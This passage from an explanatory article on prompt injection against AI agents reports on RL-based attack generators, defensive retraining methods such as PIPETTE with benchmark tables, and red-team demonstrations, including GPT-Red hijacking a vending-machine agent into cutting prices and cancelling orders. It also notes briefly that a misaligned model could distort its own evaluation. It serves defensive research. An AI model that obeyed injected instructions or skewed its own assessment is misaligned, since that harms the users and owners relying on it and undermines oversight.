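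Attackers can also send the same text to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. At a success rate of 0.07%, an injection sent to a million such agents would hijack 700 of them on average. The actual number could vary widely around that average, because all the agents run the same model and a text that works on one will tend to work on many. There could be no victims for months and then a very large number in a day. A sensible attacker would first test the injection on their own account and send only a version that worked, which would have a success rate far higher than 0.07%.

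### More attacks, weaker defence

Retraining depends on the attacks that the automated attacker finds, and developers tend to judge that attacker by how often it succeeds. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether success rate is a good measure of an attacker by comparing two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. Each tool attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers saved every injection that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

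The researchers then retrained a copy of Qwen on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, which they had not used in training. They used three attacks that were new to the models. One was a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task, one of them a version of the search that had defeated most of the twelve defences. They scored each copy by the attack that hijacked it most often. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of the tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's on 27.5%.

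He's group repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second way of retraining. The two retraining methods are reinforcement learning, which lets the model act and rewards good outcomes, and imitation, which trains it to copy what the original model did when there was no injection. The last column is for the group's own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and retraining method | Tasks hijacked (of 40), RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
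|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks, so the evidence against it is mostly the remaining gap of 19 against 11. If the two copies were equally robust, chance would produce a gap that big somewhat more often than one time in 20. The 40 tasks were also deliberately hard. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, explains that the team picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would fail in normal use.

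Part of the gap may also exist because an agent that gets less done gives an attacker less to hijack. Without any attack, the agent completed 60 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks before retraining, while the PISmith copy completed 59 and the RL-Hammer copy 53. The same effect probably also makes imitation look more effective than it is, since imitation produced low hijacking rates in the table but cut the number of tasks Llama completed from 39 to 15 or 16.

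The weaker conclusion still holds and matters to any developer. PISmith found two-thirds more working attacks on Qwen, but the extra attacks produced no visible gain in robustness.

### Rewording one trick

He and his colleagues think that both tools kept reusing a few techniques. For example, once an attacking model learns that claiming the user's task is already finished helps, it can earn its reward on many tasks with the same claim. Both tools include terms that encourage variety, but these measure only differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that their model satisfied the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one technique well but gain little resistance to others.

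To measure techniques instead of words, He's group has a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, and these lists form the columns of a matrix $X$. The group then looks for a small dictionary $D$ of basic techniques from which all the descriptions can be approximately rebuilt:

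$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - D\Gamma\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_1 .$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises using many techniques at once, so that each attack breaks down into only a few.

When a new injection works, another language model grades how fully the techniques already in the dictionary explain it. The grade $E$ runs from 0, for something new, to 1, for something completely familiar. PIPETTE-Red, the attacking half of the system, gets an additional reward of

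$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E) ,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the injection succeeded and 0 otherwise. The thousandth rewording of a known trick therefore adds almost nothing to this reward, and neither does an original injection that fails. The software rebuilds the dictionary at intervals so that each discovery soon counts as familiar.

The group used the same grading to measure how well each tool's collection explained unseen attacks. For attacks on Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 early in training, while PIPETTE-Red's eventually reached about 0.60. This supports lack of variety as an explanation, but nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and PIPETTE-Red trains on a reward built from the same kind of grade. PIPETTE-Red also collected more injections than either rival, 8,299 on Qwen, so quantity may partly explain its lower hijacking rates. He's group doesn't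 claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

*AutoPI* (November 2026) similarly argues, from the tester's side, that a collection of successful injections with few techniques weakens both training and testing, because developers reuse the injections to train the next model and test the next defence. It too warns that small edits to a text can distort the usual measures of diversity.

The finding may apply less to OpenAI's method. RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked a frozen model, so the same attack kept working. GPT-Red's opponents were trained as it attacked them. OpenAI argues that this forced GPT-Red to diversify its attacks, but hasn't published a measurement of how many distinct techniques it found.

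### Retraining without making the agent timid

PIPETTE also changes the defender's training. The simple reward $u(1-a)$ gives zero both to an agent that obeyed the attacker and to one that ignored the attacker but stopped too early, although the two need opposite corrections. PIPETTE first trains the agent to check in its written reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's request.

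The group then scores the agent's output token by token. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The software can therefore compute how likely the model would have been to write each token $y$ if someone had told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore})}{p(y \mid \text{told to obey})} .$$

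Tokens score positive if they belong to the user's task and negative if they belong to the attacker's. The final agent receives no such hints, but it has learned to write as if it had been told to ignore the injection.

The table shows the shares of the 40 hard tasks that two adaptive searches hijacked. For comparison, it includes earlier defences that also retrain the model.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
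|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its built-in training | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The training hardly changed how many tasks the models completed without attacks. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 tasks after the full training, three more than before, and the other three models stayed within one task of their original totals. The hardened Qwen3-4B ran at nearly the same speed, with differences of about half a second per task in either direction. Many of the twelve defences tested in 2025 reduced performance much more and gave less protection.

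The robustness figures need more caution. Four hijacked tasks out of 40 are compatible with a true hijacking rate of up to about 24%. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers used its standard prompts, with no information about PIPETTE. This attacker was weaker than the one in the paper's own threat model, who knows the defence. In the 2025 tests, knowing the design helped the attacker against MELON. An attacker who knew about PIPETTE's two checks would probably write injections that pass as part of the user's task, and nobody has yet reported how well that works.

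The study also ran the cycle only once. Retraining can create weaknesses that the original model didn't have, and a search against the original can't find them. A second round might be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Yin's group had the same difficulty with PISmith before changing the training.

### Attacks on agents in use

In 2026, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a working agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and controls its prices and orders. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: the agent marked an expensive item down to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.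 OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

Other demonstrations involved commercial products. VentureBeat reported that researchers had shown they could steal data through Cowork, an Anthropic agent already in use. The AI Now Institute described an attack on agents that check outside software for security flaws. An injection in the software caused the agent to compromise the computer of the user who had requested the check. This attack is hard to defend against because a security agent has to read hostile material, so it couldn't do its job if it had to avoid untrusted sources.

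All three were demonstrations by researchers. They show that injected text can have real consequences in products, not only in benchmarks, but they don't measure how often criminals succeed.

Opinions differ on what the falling scores mean. In July The Decoder suggested in its headline that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for browser agents. The same outlet recalled that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Britain's NCSC said much the same that month. Pessimists argue that training makes a model unlikely to confuse instructions with data, but doesn't make it impossible. If they are right, hard training would still lower the scores, so falling scores can't refute their argument.

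The optimists can fairly reply that a low enough attack success rate is worth having even without a guarantee. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that single attacks in another Gray Swan test succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. An improvement that large makes many crude attacks not worth sending. It is much less certain how well the improvement holds against a skilled attacker who adapts, because even a score of zero shows only that the attackers in that test failed.

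Most of these figures also come from the companies that sell the models. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could distort its own assessment this way, but did not consider the risk significant in this case.

What a hijacked agent can do depends on the access its owner has given it. The 50-cent price in the vending machine attack was the lowest the system allowed. GPT-Red could persuade the agent to do almost anything, but apparently could not get a price below that limit. A minimum price based on each item's cost would have prevented most of the loss, however badly the agent was fooled.
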